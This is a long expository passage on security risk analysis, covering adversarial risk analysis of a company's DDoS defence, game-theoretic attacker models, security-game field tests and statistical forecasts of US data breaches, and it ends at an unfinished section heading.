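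Ezell and Collins answered the decision-tree paper in *Risk Analysis* with the one-page *Response to Parnell, Smith, and Moxley, Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (2010). The following year, the journal published *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods for Counterterrorism Risk Management*, which presents the issue as a choice between tools. It assumes that an analyst can represent terrorist decisions either as the defender's uncertainties or as the attacker's decisions, and compares event trees, decision trees, game theory and combinations of them on the same illustrative problem. Parnell, Smith and Moxley had already allowed for such combinations, writing that probabilistic risk analysis still had an important role in assessing adversaries' capabilities, targets' vulnerabilities and the consequences of attacks.

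In the models of Parnell and the committee, an attacker responds to a defence by choosing a different attack. Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues (2018) later listed other responses in *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures*: attackers may hide from the defence, attack it directly, put up with its effects or reorganise themselves to compensate. A group that puts up with a defence may carry out fewer attacks for the same money, so the defence has some value even though the group never changes its target. An analyst who models only switching would miss that benefit, as well as the danger from a group that learns to disable the defence.

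## A company models its attacker's decision

Adversarial risk analysis estimates the probability of an attack by modelling the attacker's choice, using probability distributions for the attacker's unknown aims and beliefs. David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks introduced it in 2009, during the dispute over the bioterrorism assessment.

*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to a Spanish document-management company with 60 staff and 90 computers. The example is based on a real company, but the case is simplified and the data are disguised. The company must choose security controls and insurance for the coming year. It faces fires, computer viruses and a competitor who might knock its website offline to win its customers. The competitor would use a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which thousands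 of hijacked computers flood a site with traffic.

### The missing probability

The company's side of the problem is ordinary decision analysis. For each defence d, it considers every possible attack a and outcome s, and gives each outcome a utility u, a number that expresses how good or bad the outcome would be for the company. It then chooses the defence with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of d = sum over all a and s of p(a | d) × p(s | d, a) × u(d, s)

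Engineers can estimate p(s | d, a), the probability of each outcome given the defence and the attack, and the company knows its own utilities. But it doesn't know p(a | d), the probability of each attack if it adopts defence d. It needs a separate set of these probabilities for every defence.

To estimate p(a | d), the probability of attack a against defence d, the analyst writes down the attacker's problem: his options, what each would cost, what he would gain, and how likely he thinks he is to succeed or be caught. If she knew all this exactly, she could predict which attack he would choose against each defence. She doesn't, so she replaces each unknown quantity with a probability distribution. A computer draws one value from each distribution to simulate one attacker, then finds the attack he would choose against a particular defence. It repeats this 1,000 times, and the share of simulated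 attackers who choose attack a is the estimate of p(a | d). The analyst does the same for each defence and puts the results into the company's formula.

### The competitor's choice

Some of the company's inputs are based on good data. The fire brigade in the city of Vitoria recorded 147 fires in five years among roughly 1,300 industrial buildings, which gives a yearly probability of just over 2%. The company values its premises at €5 million, its computers at €200,000 and next year's profits at €1.5 million. The analysts assume it would lose all its customers if its site were down for a total of five to eight days.

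The competitor can launch up to 30 attacks, one a day. Renting the hijacked computers costs about €33 an hour, or €792 per attack. An average attack lasts four hours and sends about 5 gigabits of traffic per second. An attack works if its traffic exceeds what the company's protection can absorb. The competitor gains all the business the company loses. Experts put the chance of detection at 0.2% per attack, and detection would cost the competitor about €2.4 million. Rios Insua and colleagues give ranges for most of these figures and also assume that the competitor is strongly attracted to risk.

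They simulated 1,000 competitors for each level of protection. The averages in the last column come from their published distributions:

| Protection (gigabits per second) | Price | Competitors who attack | Average number of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 100% | 27.8 |
| 2 | €2,400 | 100% | 27.8 |
| 5 | €3,600 | 100% | 26.6 |
| 10 | €4,800 | 100% | 21.3 |
| 1,000 | €12,000 | 0% | 0 |

The company can also buy a firewall, a fire detection system, staff training and one of three insurance policies, which makes 160 possible combinations. The best combination is the strongest protection, the firewall, the fire detection system and the most comprehensive insurance. The controls alone cost €15,750. On the company's utility scale, this combination is equivalent to losing about €20,000 for certain, and the worst is equivalent to losing about €825,000 for certain.

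The ranking is less certain near the top, where the three best combinations are within about €2,200 of each other. The analysts simulated 1,000 years for each combination, and only about 22 of those years would include a fire, so the order of the top three may be due to chance. They recommend checking how the result changes with the inputs, because the top options are so close and many of the inputs are judgements.

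The company's decision to buy the €12,000 protection depends heavily on two of these judgements. If it bought the €4,800 protection instead, only about 3% of attacks would get through. An average attack would then earn the competitor about €1,200 and cost about €5,650, mostly because of the risk of detection. (These figures include the conversion into euros that the printed formula for lost business omits.) A competitor who compared average gains with average costs would not attack. The simulated competitors attack anyway, probably in large part because the analysts assumed that they like taking risks.

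The other judgement is that the competitor is willing to commit a crime at all, as all 1,000 simulated competitors are. If the real one attacks as often as they do when the company has the €4,800 protection, the company can expect to lose about €25,000, which justifies paying €7,200 more for the strongest protection. But if the company thinks there is less than about a 28% chance that its competitor is willing to commit a crime, the cheaper protection is better on average.

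### An example to work by hand

In the case study, the probability of an attack is either 100% or 0%. An example with invented figures illustrates a probability in between. An attacker would gain €200,000 from a successful attack. The defender thinks the attacker's estimate of his chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, and his cost anywhere from €20,000 to €80,000. The attacker will attack if his expected gain exceeds his cost.

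His expected gain is 200 times his chance of success, so it lies between 20 and 100. A quarter of the time it is above 80, and he attacks whatever his cost. The rest of the time, gain and cost both lie between 20 and 80, and the gain is larger in half of these cases. The probability of an attack is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%.

Attackers who expect to succeed are more likely to go ahead, so the average chance of success is 30% over all possible attackers but 36% among those who attack. If the attackers' estimates are correct, the probability of a successful attack is 0.625 × 0.36 = 22.5%.

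Now suppose the defender installs a control that halves the chance of success, and the attacker knows it. His expected gain falls to between 10 and 50. A quarter of the time the gain is below 20 and he does not attack. Otherwise, his cost is above 50 half the time, which rules out an attack, and in the remaining cases his gain exceeds his cost half the time. The probability of an attack is therefore 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 18.75%. An attack succeeds 20% of the time, so the probability of a successful attack is 3.75%.

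An analyst who assumed the probability of attack stayed at 62.5% would have predicted 0.625 × 0.18 = 11.25%, three times the correct figure. This mistake makes the control look less effective than it is, because many attackers give up on the firm instead of finding another way in. The same mistake made the email filters look more effective than they were. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues give a similar example in which a defence reduces the probability of an attack from 92% to 43%.

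### Where the deterred attackers go

The control in the example reduces the probability of a successful attack by 18.75 percentage points. Of these, 3.75 come from attackers who still try but fail more often, and 15 come from attackers who stay away. If the attackers who stay away turn to an unprotected firm that offers the same gain, cost and chance of success, the 15 points of risk move to that firm. An attacker who compared the two firms from the start would always choose the unprotected one, and the control would then not reduce the total risk.

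The first firm can reasonably count the whole reduction as a benefit to itself, but a government deciding whether to subsidise the control cannot. The analyst can include displacement in the model by giving the attacker an alternative to doing nothing. Suppose he could earn 30 elsewhere after costs. He would then attack the firm with a probability of only 26% without the control, and never with it. The firm's estimated risk is lower than before because the attacker may choose another victim, who then bears the risk.

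Displacement to other firms matters less in the Spanish case because the competitor profits only by taking this company's customers. But he could respond to strong protection by bribing an employee or stealing data, and the analysts did not include those options.

### What game theory assumes both sides know

Game theorists also model both sides as decision makers. In a Nash equilibrium, their central concept, neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. To calculate one, they usually assume common knowledge, which means that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, say this assumption is often unrealistic. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, add that terrorists and governments try to hide their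 aims and beliefs from each other.

The invented example shows how the assumption can exaggerate a control's effect. Suppose a game theorist uses the average figures, a 30% chance of success and a cost of 50, as if both sides knew them to be exact. The attacker's expected gain of 60 exceeds the cost, so the attack is certain. The control reduces the gain to 30, which is less than the cost, so the attack is impossible. The control then appears to reduce the chance of a successful attack from 30% to zero, whereas an analyst who allows for uncertainty about the attacker expects it to fall from 22.5% to 3.75%. A firm that believed the game theorist would see no reason to insure against the remaining 3.75% risk.

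Game theory can also handle players with private information. In 1967, John Harsanyi proposed treating each player as one of several possible types, with a probability for each. Both sides must still agree on these probabilities and know that they agree. But if the attacker sees the defence before he chooses, as in the company's case, he doesn't need to know what the defender believes. Banks and colleagues show that Harsanyi's approach and adversarial risk analysis then lead to the same defence. In this case, adversarial risk analysis mainly adds a procedure for working out the types and their probabilities. The two approaches can recommend different defences when each side chooses without seeing the other's choice.

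### Attackers who stop thinking early or make mistakes

The simulated competitors always choose the option with the highest expected utility. People don't always do this, and according to *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013), Nash equilibrium often fails to describe how even professional game theorists play. An analyst can instead model the attacker as deciding in a more realistic way.

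Level-k reasoning assumes that people think only a limited number of steps ahead. A level-0 attacker ignores the defender and, for example, keeps sending phishing emails out of habit. A level-1 defender expects this and protects her email. A level-2 attacker expects that protection and tries the login page instead, so a level-3 defender protects the login page too. Banks and colleagues report that people rarely go beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess.

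The best defence changes with each level, and all the predictions depend on what the level-0 attacker does. In *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016), Wright and Leyton-Brown searched for better descriptions of level-0 behaviour. An analyst who is unsure how far an attacker thinks ahead can assign a probability to each level and average the predictions.

In a quantal response model, the attacker usually picks the better option but sometimes picks a worse one, and he does so more often when the options are close in value. In the usual formula, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(λu), where u is the option's expected utility and λ measures how accurately the attacker chooses. Suppose one target has an expected utility of 60 and another has 40. With λ at 0, he is equally likely to pick either. He picks the better target 73% of the time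 with λ at 0.05, and 98% of the time with λ at 0.2.

The attacker's errors matter most when the defender has made two targets almost equally attractive. If the targets are worth 50 and 49 to the attacker, an attacker with λ at 0.05 chooses the second 49% of the time. A perfect maximiser would always attack the first, so a defender who expects one might think it safe to neglect the second. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) describes planning for quantal response as insurance against misjudging the attacker.

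A model can combine limited reasoning with errors. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) describes players who respond, with errors, to opponents who reason one level below them. The 2013 comparison tested several such models on choices the researchers had not used to fit them, and recommended one that combined the two ideas.

The company's probabilities express what it doesn't know about a competitor who makes no mistakes, so better intelligence would bring them closer to 0 or 1. If an attacker is inconsistent because he makes these errors, some uncertainty would remain even if the company knew his aims perfectly.

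### Tests on volunteers, passengers and poachers

Most tests of predicted attacker behaviour come from security games, in which a defender sets a randomised schedule of patrols or checks and an attacker observes it before choosing a target. Security agencies have used such games to schedule checkpoints at Los Angeles airport and assign US air marshals to flights. *Improving Resource Allocation Strategies Against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) notes that most of the deployed systems assumed perfectly rational attackers.

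Researchers tested that assumption by asking people to play the attacker. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) describes experiments by Pita and colleagues in which the players had only limited observations of the defender's schedule. The defender did best with a strategy that allowed for a bias in how people estimate what they haven't seen.

It was less clear whether defenders should model such biases or avoid modelling the attacker. MATCH, a robust method that uses no attacker model, had outperformed the leading model of attackers' choices. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, then tested an improved quantal-response model on online workers and security intelligence experts. The experts behaved more rationally than the online workers, but the model still did better against them than a method that assumed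 perfect rationality. Its advantage over MATCH was smaller against the experts. These results support allowing for attackers' errors, but the players chose from a fixed list of targets, whereas real attackers can invent new methods.

Nobody can run a controlled experiment with real terrorists. According to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), the only security-game system with a true field evaluation was TRUSTS, which schedules patrols on the Los Angeles Metro. Its developers could run trials there because the patrols also dealt with fare evasion and ordinary crime.

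Researchers have also tested predictions about poachers. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) uses past records to predict where poachers will strike. In one version, its developers modelled the utility of an area to a poacher as a weighted sum of the area's features. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes an eight-month trial in which rangers went to 27 areas that the model had rated as either high or low threat. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) reports that in further trials in Uganda and Cambodia, the predictions strongly distinguished between more and less threatened areas. Rangers in one reserve confiscated more than 1,000 snares in one month.

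The snares alone are weak evidence for the model, since rangers might have found many without it. The comparison between high-threat and low-threat areas is better evidence, but it shows only that the model can predict where poachers go under familiar patrols. A defender also needs to know where they will go after the patrols change. *AI for Social Impact* leaves the interaction between the predictions and the patrol-planning game to future work. Poachers also leave plenty of data, as ankle biters and larcenists do, so success with them is weaker evidence about focused attackers.

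### Has the judgement only moved?

A sceptic may object that the analyst has merely exchanged a guess about the attack for guesses about the attacker's gains, costs and beliefs. In the invented example, the result does depend on the guess about his gain:

| Gain from success | Attack, no control | Attack, with control | Successful attack, no control | Successful attack, with control | Reduction in successful attacks |
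|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 42% | 9% | 15.9% | 1.8% | 14.1 points |
| 200 | 62.5% | 18.75% | 22.5% | 3.75% | 18.75 points |
| 300 | 83% | 42% | 27.3% | 7.9% | 19.4 points |

The probability of an attack without the control nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom. The benefit of the control varies much less, from 14 to 19 points. An error in estimating the attacker's gain would therefore mislead an insurer setting a premium more than a firm deciding whether to buy the control. Other errors could matter more to the firm, as an error in estimating the competitor's taste for risk does in the Spanish case.

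Splitting up the judgement helps because some of the parts have market prices, such as the rent for hijacked computers, and different experts can estimate the others. Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues also argue that the method gives more precise probabilities, but their comparison doesn't support this. They give a variance of 0.056 for a direct estimate and about 0.00002 for a modelled one. The first figure describes an expert with almost no idea of the probability, while the second is only the random error in a simulation with 10,000 draws. For a probability of two-thirds, that error is (2/3 × 1/3)/10,000, or 0.000022. More draws would reduce it further without adding any information about the attacker.

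Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) provide more relevant evidence in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*. In April 2019 they asked 96 people in Spain for the probability that Theresa May, then British prime minister, would call an election within 30 days. They asked similar questions about a cannabis drink from Coca-Cola and a tennis tournament for Rafael Nadal. For each question, participants also estimated the decision-maker's chance of success and the lowest chance at which the decision-maker would act. The researchers used four different rules to combine these two answers into a new forecast.

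One rule predicted that the person would certainly act if the chance of success exceeded the minimum. It had worse Brier scores than the participants' direct forecasts. The other three rules allowed for uncertainty or errors, and all had better scores, with little difference between them. Even so, about half the forecasts under each rule scored worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

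The improvement may have little to do with thinking about the other person's decision. The three successful rules pull forecasts towards 50%, and one of them, a form of quantal response, can't give a probability below 27% or above 73%. Staying closer to 50% helps people who know little about a question, and Gomez and colleagues found that the rules helped the worst forecasters and harmed the best. They didn't test whether moving the direct forecasts towards 50% would have worked as well. There is better evidence that considering the decision helps. Most participants kept their original forecasts after doing so, but those who changed them improved their Brier scores by an average of 0.05. All these results come from three events, none of which was an attack.

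Modelling the attacker can also change a decision without showing which decision is right. Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, considered an organisation that wants to stop employees from stealing data. The attack probabilities from their model differed considerably from those based on first intuition, and led them to choose a different defence, software that detects unusual behaviour. When they added the organisation's culture to the model, staff training was the best choice with either set of probabilities. They wrote that analysts needed a way to check how errors in the inputs affect the result, but that nobody had yet developed one.

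### When to stop reasoning about reasoning

If the attacker can't see the defence, he has to guess it, so the defender has to estimate what he will guess. His guess may depend on what he thinks she expects him to do, and so on without end. Game theorists avoid this regress by assuming common knowledge. Rios and Rios Insua recommend modelling further levels of guessing for as long as the defender has information to add, then using a distribution that expresses ignorance. If the recommended defence changes when she varies that last distribution, she needs more intelligence before relying on the recommendation.

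One of their examples shows what can go wrong. A defender has divided her resources equally between two sites. An attacker can see any resources she moves but doesn't know the original division, and she believes he overestimates the defences at site 1. After several levels of reasoning, under the model, she should move 15% of the total from site 1 to site 2. The model gives a 94% probability that he will then attack site 2, where his chance of success is 35%, compared with 50% at either site under the equal division.

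But if the defender is wrong about what the attacker believes, she has left site 1 with only 35% of her resources, and an attack there would succeed 65% of the time. A cautious defender might prefer the equal division, which doesn't depend on guessing what he believes. The extra levels of reasoning are most useful when the defender has evidence of what the attacker thinks, such as intercepted messages.

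In many cybersecurity decisions, the regress barely arises. In the Spanish case, the analysts assume that the competitor can scan the company's network and see its protection, so he doesn't have to guess. The regress does arise with defences designed to stay hidden, such as decoy servers.

### How much use the method has had

In their overview, Banks and colleagues list applications to piracy off Somalia, railway security, drones and the online surveillance of terrorists, among others. Most are demonstrations by researchers, and the overview does not compare any of the predicted attack probabilities with later attacks. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) adds a study of convoy routes during an urban insurgency, in which a simulated traveller benefits from considering what type of opponent she faces.

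One reason is effort. The Spanish company faced one attacker using one type of attack, and the analysts still had to specify his costs, expected gains, fear of detection and attitude to risk. A firm with ten kinds of attackers would need ten such models. Rios Insua and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes more work than the usual risk ratings and recommend it mainly where the stakes are high, as with critical infrastructure.

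Software can reduce the work of keeping a model up to date. *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (Wang and Neil, 2021) replaces the repeated random draws with a network of linked probabilities, which the defender can update as she observes attacks or their consequences. Updating helps most with attackers who strike often enough to be observed.

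A security provider could also test the model properly on such attackers. It could take 200 similar firms, install a control at 100 chosen at random, and count how many in each group are attacked. If the firms resembled the one in the invented example and each faced its own attacker, the model would predict attacks on about 62 of the firms without the control and 19 of those with it. If the attackers could move between firms, some would leave the protected firms for the unprotected ones. The provider would then need a third group, in an area where no firm had the control, to separate deterrence from displacement.

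## Data breaches: a statistical forecast against the belief that attacks were growing

Analysts model an attacker's choice mainly because they have too few past attacks to count. Data breaches, in which someone steals personal records or an organisation exposes them by accident, are common enough to forecast from past data. In February 2015 the US health insurer Anthem lost 80 million records to attackers, five months after the retailer Home Depot lost 56 million card numbers. Security companies were reporting steep growth, and politicians were proposing new disclosure laws. In *Hype and Heavy Tails* (2015), Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest tested whether breaches had become larger or more frequent and found no increase over ten years. They kept that conclusion in the 2016 journal version. They also published probabilities for future breaches of given sizes by given dates, so anyone can compare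 their forecasts with what happened.

### How one breach moves an average

A heavy-tailed distribution is one in which rare, very large events account for much of the total. Suppose 100 breaches in one year expose 10,000 records each. The next year, 99 breaches again expose 10,000 records each, but the hundredth is as large as Anthem's. The average rises from 10,000 to 809,900, while the median, the size in the middle of the ranked list, stays at 10,000. Heights are not heavy-tailed, so adding the tallest person alive to a group of 99 ordinary adults would raise the group's average height by less than a centimetre.

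In the data that Edwards and colleagues used, the median malicious breach exposed 3,141 records. The breach sizes fit a log-normal distribution well, so their logarithms follow a bell curve. The published parameters imply a mean of about 680,000 records, more than 200 times the median. Log-normal distributions often arise when things grow by a percentage of their current size, as companies do. The researchers speculate that breach sizes follow the same pattern because larger companies hold more customer records.

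Yearly totals from such a distribution can vary widely even when the underlying process stays the same. The security company Symantec reported that the number of exposed records rose by 493% from 2012 to 2013. Its total included a breach of 200 million records that later reports revised to 3.1 million, which reduces the rise to 282%. When Edwards and colleagues simulated breaches from an unchanging process, 17.6% of year-to-year changes were at least that large, so a single jump in exposed records is weak evidence of growth.

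They made the same argument about the 62% rise in the number of breaches that Symantec reported, which they say happened in 14% of simulated transitions. That figure is hard to reconcile with their own model, which produces about 73 malicious breaches a year with a standard deviation of about 10, so a 62% rise should occur less than 1% of the time. Only the sizes of breaches have a heavy tail, so chance is a much poorer explanation for a large rise in their number than for a large rise in their size.

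### Looking for a trend

The data came from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a Californian non-profit that kept a public list of US breaches. By 15 September 2015 the list had 4,571 entries. Edwards and colleagues used only the 2,253 that gave a number of records. They classed 1,412 as negligent, such as lost laptops, and 781 as malicious, mostly hacking and theft by insiders.

For each group they modelled size and frequency separately. The centre of the size distribution, on a logarithmic scale, could change over time:

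centre = b₀ + b₁t + b₂t² + ...

Here t is the number of years since the start of 2005, and a positive b₁ on its own would mean steady growth. The model also lets the average number of breaches per day change in a similar way. Daily counts followed a negative binomial distribution, which allows for more bunching than independent events at a constant rate would produce. The bunching could arise because different kinds of breach have different rates, or because companies prefer to announce bad news before a holiday.

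Adding terms to a formula always improves its fit to past data, even if the terms only capture noise. The researchers therefore chose between formulas using the Bayesian information criterion, which equals k × log(n) − 2L, where k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points and L is the log-likelihood, a measure of fit. A lower value is better, so an extra term must improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for adding parameters. No trend term met this standard for the size or frequency of breaches in either group. The result was the same for breaches of 500,000 records or more.

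Breach sizes may still have grown. They vary so much that 781 malicious breaches can reveal only a strong trend. If the typical size had grown by about 10% a year, almost tripling over the period, the criterion would have had only an even chance of detecting it. The analysis is good evidence against sustained growth on the scale of the alarming headlines, but much weaker evidence against moderate growth.

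The conclusion about size also depended on a few months of data. The draft used data up to February 2015, and in its best model the size of malicious breaches fell by more than a tenth each year. By September the dataset had only 14 more malicious breaches, but the best model had no trend in size.

### Checking the forecasts

To make forecasts, the researchers simulated thousands of possible futures and counted how many contained at least one breach of a given size:

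| Records exposed | Draft: one year from February 2015 | Journal: one year from September 2015 | Journal: three years from September 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million or more | 97% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 5 million or more | 52% | 75.6% | 98.2% |
| 10 million or more | 31% | 53.6% | 88.9% |
| 80 million or more | 3.2% | 9.77% | 25.7% |
| 130 million or more | 1.7% | 5.82% | 16.2% |

The journal labels these as forecasts of malicious breaches, but the published parameters reproduce the journal's figures only if accidental exposures are included. A fair test should therefore count both.

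The draft's forecasts failed within months. By September 2015, the health insurer Premera had lost 11 million records, the US Office of Personnel Management 21.5 million and the dating site Ashley Madison 37 million. One breach of more than 10 million records would have been compatible with a 31% forecast, but if that forecast had been right and breaches were independent, the chance of three or more in a full year would have been about 0.65%. This is strong evidence against the draft's model, in which malicious breaches were shrinking.

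The draft already contained a sign that its model underestimated the chance of very large breaches. Breaches as large as those at Home Depot and Anthem both occurred within the same 413 days in only 0.07% of its simulations. Edwards and colleagues checked this by hand. They multiplied the expected number of breaches, 256, by the shares of past breaches that had been as large as Home Depot's (0.0022) and Anthem's (0.0013), and got 0.07% again. But any of the 256 could have been the first large breach and any of the others the second, so they should have multiplied by the number of breaches twice. The correct answer from those frequencies is about 9%, or about 4% if the record excludes Home Depot and Anthem.

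The journal version did better. Its three-year period ended in September 2018, and by then the credit bureau Equifax had disclosed a large breach. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) lists it at 145.5 million records. The model had put the probability of a breach of 130 million or more at 16.2%, so Equifax alone is no reason to reject it. Equifax also gives the model little support. All five events in the table's three-year forecasts occurred, but one breach accounted for all of them, so the forecasts amount to roughly one test.

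Yahoo's breach is harder to reconcile with the forecast. The company disclosed it in December 2016 and later raised its size to 3 billion accounts, nearly 30% of all the records in Wheatley and colleagues' count for the United States since 2005. Under the journal version's parameters, a breach that large had about a 0.3% chance of occurring in three years. Two breaches of at least 130 million records, as Equifax's and Yahoo's were, had about a 1.4% chance in the same period.

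Yahoo's breach belongs in the test, even though the theft took place in 2013, before the forecast period, because the Clearinghouse dates breaches by when they become public. Dating it by the theft would create a different problem. Edwards and colleagues had supported their finding of no growth by pointing out that the largest breach in their data, 130 million card numbers from Heartland Payment Systems, dated from 2009, but a breach 23 times as large had already happened and nobody had reported it.

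The Yahoo case doesn't prove that breaches were growing, because a constant process with a heavier tail could also have produced it. The researchers had noticed that breaches of more than a million records didn't fit their curve exactly. They suggested that the mismatch might be noise, or that large breaches were more likely to be reported.

### A rival forecast, and growth in hacking

*The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) covered the same years but reached the opposite conclusion about the trend, finding that the tail of breach sizes was becoming heavier. It estimated that a breach of more than 50,000 records had a 10% chance of exceeding 10 million. The journal version of Edwards and colleagues' model gives a chance of about 3.5% for malicious breaches.

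Wheatley and colleagues also estimated a maximum breach size of about 200 million records and expected it to grow to about 300 million within five years. Yahoo's breach was ten times that larger figure. Their forecast was worse here than the log-normal one, which gave such a breach a tiny probability but did not rule it out. Breaches did get larger, as they had expected, but they were wrong to think they could estimate the maximum from past breaches.

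The 2019 study, which used data up to September 2017, helps explain the disagreement. Wheatley and colleagues also found a constant rate when they counted every kind of breach above 50,000 records. But for hacking by outsiders alone, they found growth of about 8% a year for breaches above 10,000 records and 19% a year for those above a million. They described the sizes with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a breach above some threshold u exceeds a larger size x is (x/u)^(−α), so a smaller α means a heavier tail. Before 2007, α was between 0.6 and 0.7, so 20% to 25% of hacks above any given size were more than ten times that size. After 2015, α was between 0.3 and 0.4, and the share was 40% to 50%.

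Edwards and colleagues grouped 469 hacks with 282 insider cases. Wheatley and colleagues found no clear growth in the size of insider breaches, so combining the two could have hidden growth in hacking. The later study also included two more years of data, with some very large breaches. Its estimate for the largest hacks is based on only 88 events, so the true growth rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 27% a year. Even so, someone estimating the threat from adaptive attackers should give more weight to the hacking trend than to a total that includes lost laptops.

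### What wider reviews found

The dispute extended beyond these two groups. In *SoK*, Woods and Böhme (2021) reviewed empirical studies of harm from cyber incidents and described the increasing frequency of data breaches as contested. They also concluded that neither typical nor extreme losses were exceptional, and that stock market reactions to incidents were becoming less damaging.

Estimates of loss vary even more than estimates of frequency. Edwards and colleagues tried two cost models. A breach the size of Anthem's would cost $16 billion at a flat $201 per record, but about $2.1 billion under a formula in which cost rises more slowly than size. Wheatley and colleagues noted that media reports on breaches of more than 50 million records imply only $1 to $5 per record, or $80 million to $400 million for Anthem. The flat-rate estimate is at least 40 times the media-based one, whereas the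 draft and the journal version differ only threefold on the chance of such a breach. Better cost data might therefore improve an organisation's estimate of its expected loss more than a better forecast of frequency would.

A 2022 review by Woods and Walter collected estimates of likelihood from 48 studies. Such estimates can differ greatly between sources. Wheatley and colleagues cite a survey in which 28% of firms had a breach of moderate size in 2018. That rate would mean about 30,000 breaches a year among the roughly 109,000 US firms with more than 100 employees. The Clearinghouse's list averaged about 430 a year, even though it also covered hospitals, universities and government. Neither figure is a safe base rate, because many breaches never become public, a survey may attract firms that have had one, and the two sources may define a breach differently.

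Kuypers and Paté-Cornell instead used the incident records of one large organisation. Such records include small incidents that never reach a public list, and the analyst can find out how many computers and employees were at risk. The records provide good base rates for frequent incidents such as malware infections, but those rates may not apply to an organisation with different defences. They also provide little evidence about breaches larger than any the organisation has suffered, and if losses are heavy-tailed, such breaches may account for most of the expected loss.

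### Reported breaches and actual breaches

A trend in reported breaches shows the trend in actual breaches only if the share that becomes public stays constant. Edwards and colleagues cite informal surveys in which between 60% and 89% of security incidents went unreported. If the share reported rose from 20% to 40%, the number of reported breaches would double with no change in the number of actual breaches.

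Changes in the law can have a larger effect than that. When Australia made notification compulsory, reports rose by 712% from the previous year, when the scheme was voluntary. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) argues that such changes help to explain why studies of US breaches contradict each other. California began requiring reports to its attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, in 2012, and Washington state followed in 2015. The Clearinghouse took much of its data from these offices, so new laws probably added breaches to its list.

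If reporting was becoming more complete, the flat count in *Hype and heavy tails* could mean that the real number of breaches was falling. But the Clearinghouse recorded noticeably fewer breaches outside medicine after 2012, so other researchers suspected that its collection had become less complete, which would hide growth. Since nobody knows the size of either effect, the count is compatible with a modest rise or fall in breaches.

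Reporting rules also affect how large breaches appear. Indiana requires a report of every breach that affects a resident, while Washington requires one only if the breach affects more than 500. As a result, 90% of the breaches on Washington's list affect more than 500 state residents, compared with 7% on Indiana's. Adding a state like Indiana to a national list will make the typical breach appear smaller.

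To avoid these problems, Avanzi and colleagues analysed the records of eight states separately and used only periods after reporting to the attorney general had become compulsory. They also corrected for reporting delays, which had grown. For breaches affecting more than 500 Californians, 65% of reports took two quarters to arrive in early 2012 and three quarters by the end of 2021. If 260 reports have arrived by the time 65% normally would have, the estimated total is 260/0.65 = 400. An analyst who compared the raw 260 with 400 for an earlier, complete quarter would wrongly conclude that breaches had fallen.

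After these corrections, frequency in all the states was fairly stable before 2020 and rose from 2020 to the end of the data in 2021. This is better evidence of an increase than a longer national list would be, because the rules within each state changed less. However, one attack can add many breaches to the total, because when hackers break into a shared supplier, each affected client has to file its own report. The Clearinghouse would have counted such an attack once. Some of the rise could therefore come from firms sharing more suppliers, and Avanzi and colleagues could not tell how much.

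### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

More recent work shows how much a current estimate depends on how analysts treat older data. *IRIS 2025* (2025), from Cyentia, a firm that sells risk data, covers 15 years of cyber incidents. In a later post, Cyentia explains three ways to estimate the chance, as of January 2026, that a firm will have at least one incident in the next twelve months.

Suppose the share of similar firms with an incident was 4% in 2021, then 5%, 6%, 8%, and 10% in 2025. A backward-looking estimate averages the five years and gives 6.6%. A second method fits a curve through the years and takes its latest point, about 10%. A forward-looking estimate extends the curve through 2026 and gives 12% if the share rises by two percentage points again. The backward-looking estimate is the most stable, but it is too low if the risk is still rising. Although the forward-looking estimate is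 the most current, it has the widest margin of error, and a change in attackers' methods could make it too high or too low.

Cyentia's version of the first method uses all 49 twelve-month periods within the five years, with a new one starting each month. These overlap heavily, so they contain no more information than five separate years. An analyst who treated them as 49 independent observations would be far too confident in the result.

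Cyentia adds that forecasts like these can be checked later, a practice it calls "fairly unheard of" in cybersecurity analysis. Checking them requires reliable outcome data, which the United States lacks, according to the Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs*. When government auditors criticised the 2023 national cybersecurity strategy for having no measures of outcomes, the White House office responsible replied that such measures "do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general". Recent US rules require listed companies to disclose serious incidents, and a 2022 law provides for reports from operators of critical infrastructure. Better reporting should eventually make trends easier to measure, but it may first cause a jump in the number of recorded incidents, as it did in Australia.

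A rise can also come from a change in who is at risk. Suppose the yearly chance of an incident falls from 1% to 0.8% for small firms and from 10% to 8% for large ones, while large firms grow from a tenth of the sample to half. The overall rate rises from 1.9% to 4.4%, although both kinds of firm have become safer. This is Simpson's paradox, which *Sometimes Three Rights Really Do Make a Wrong*, a 2017 conference paper, applies to cybersecurity indicators. Because the paper uses randomly simulated data, it shows only that the paradox could hide an improvement.

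### When a low count means that defence worked

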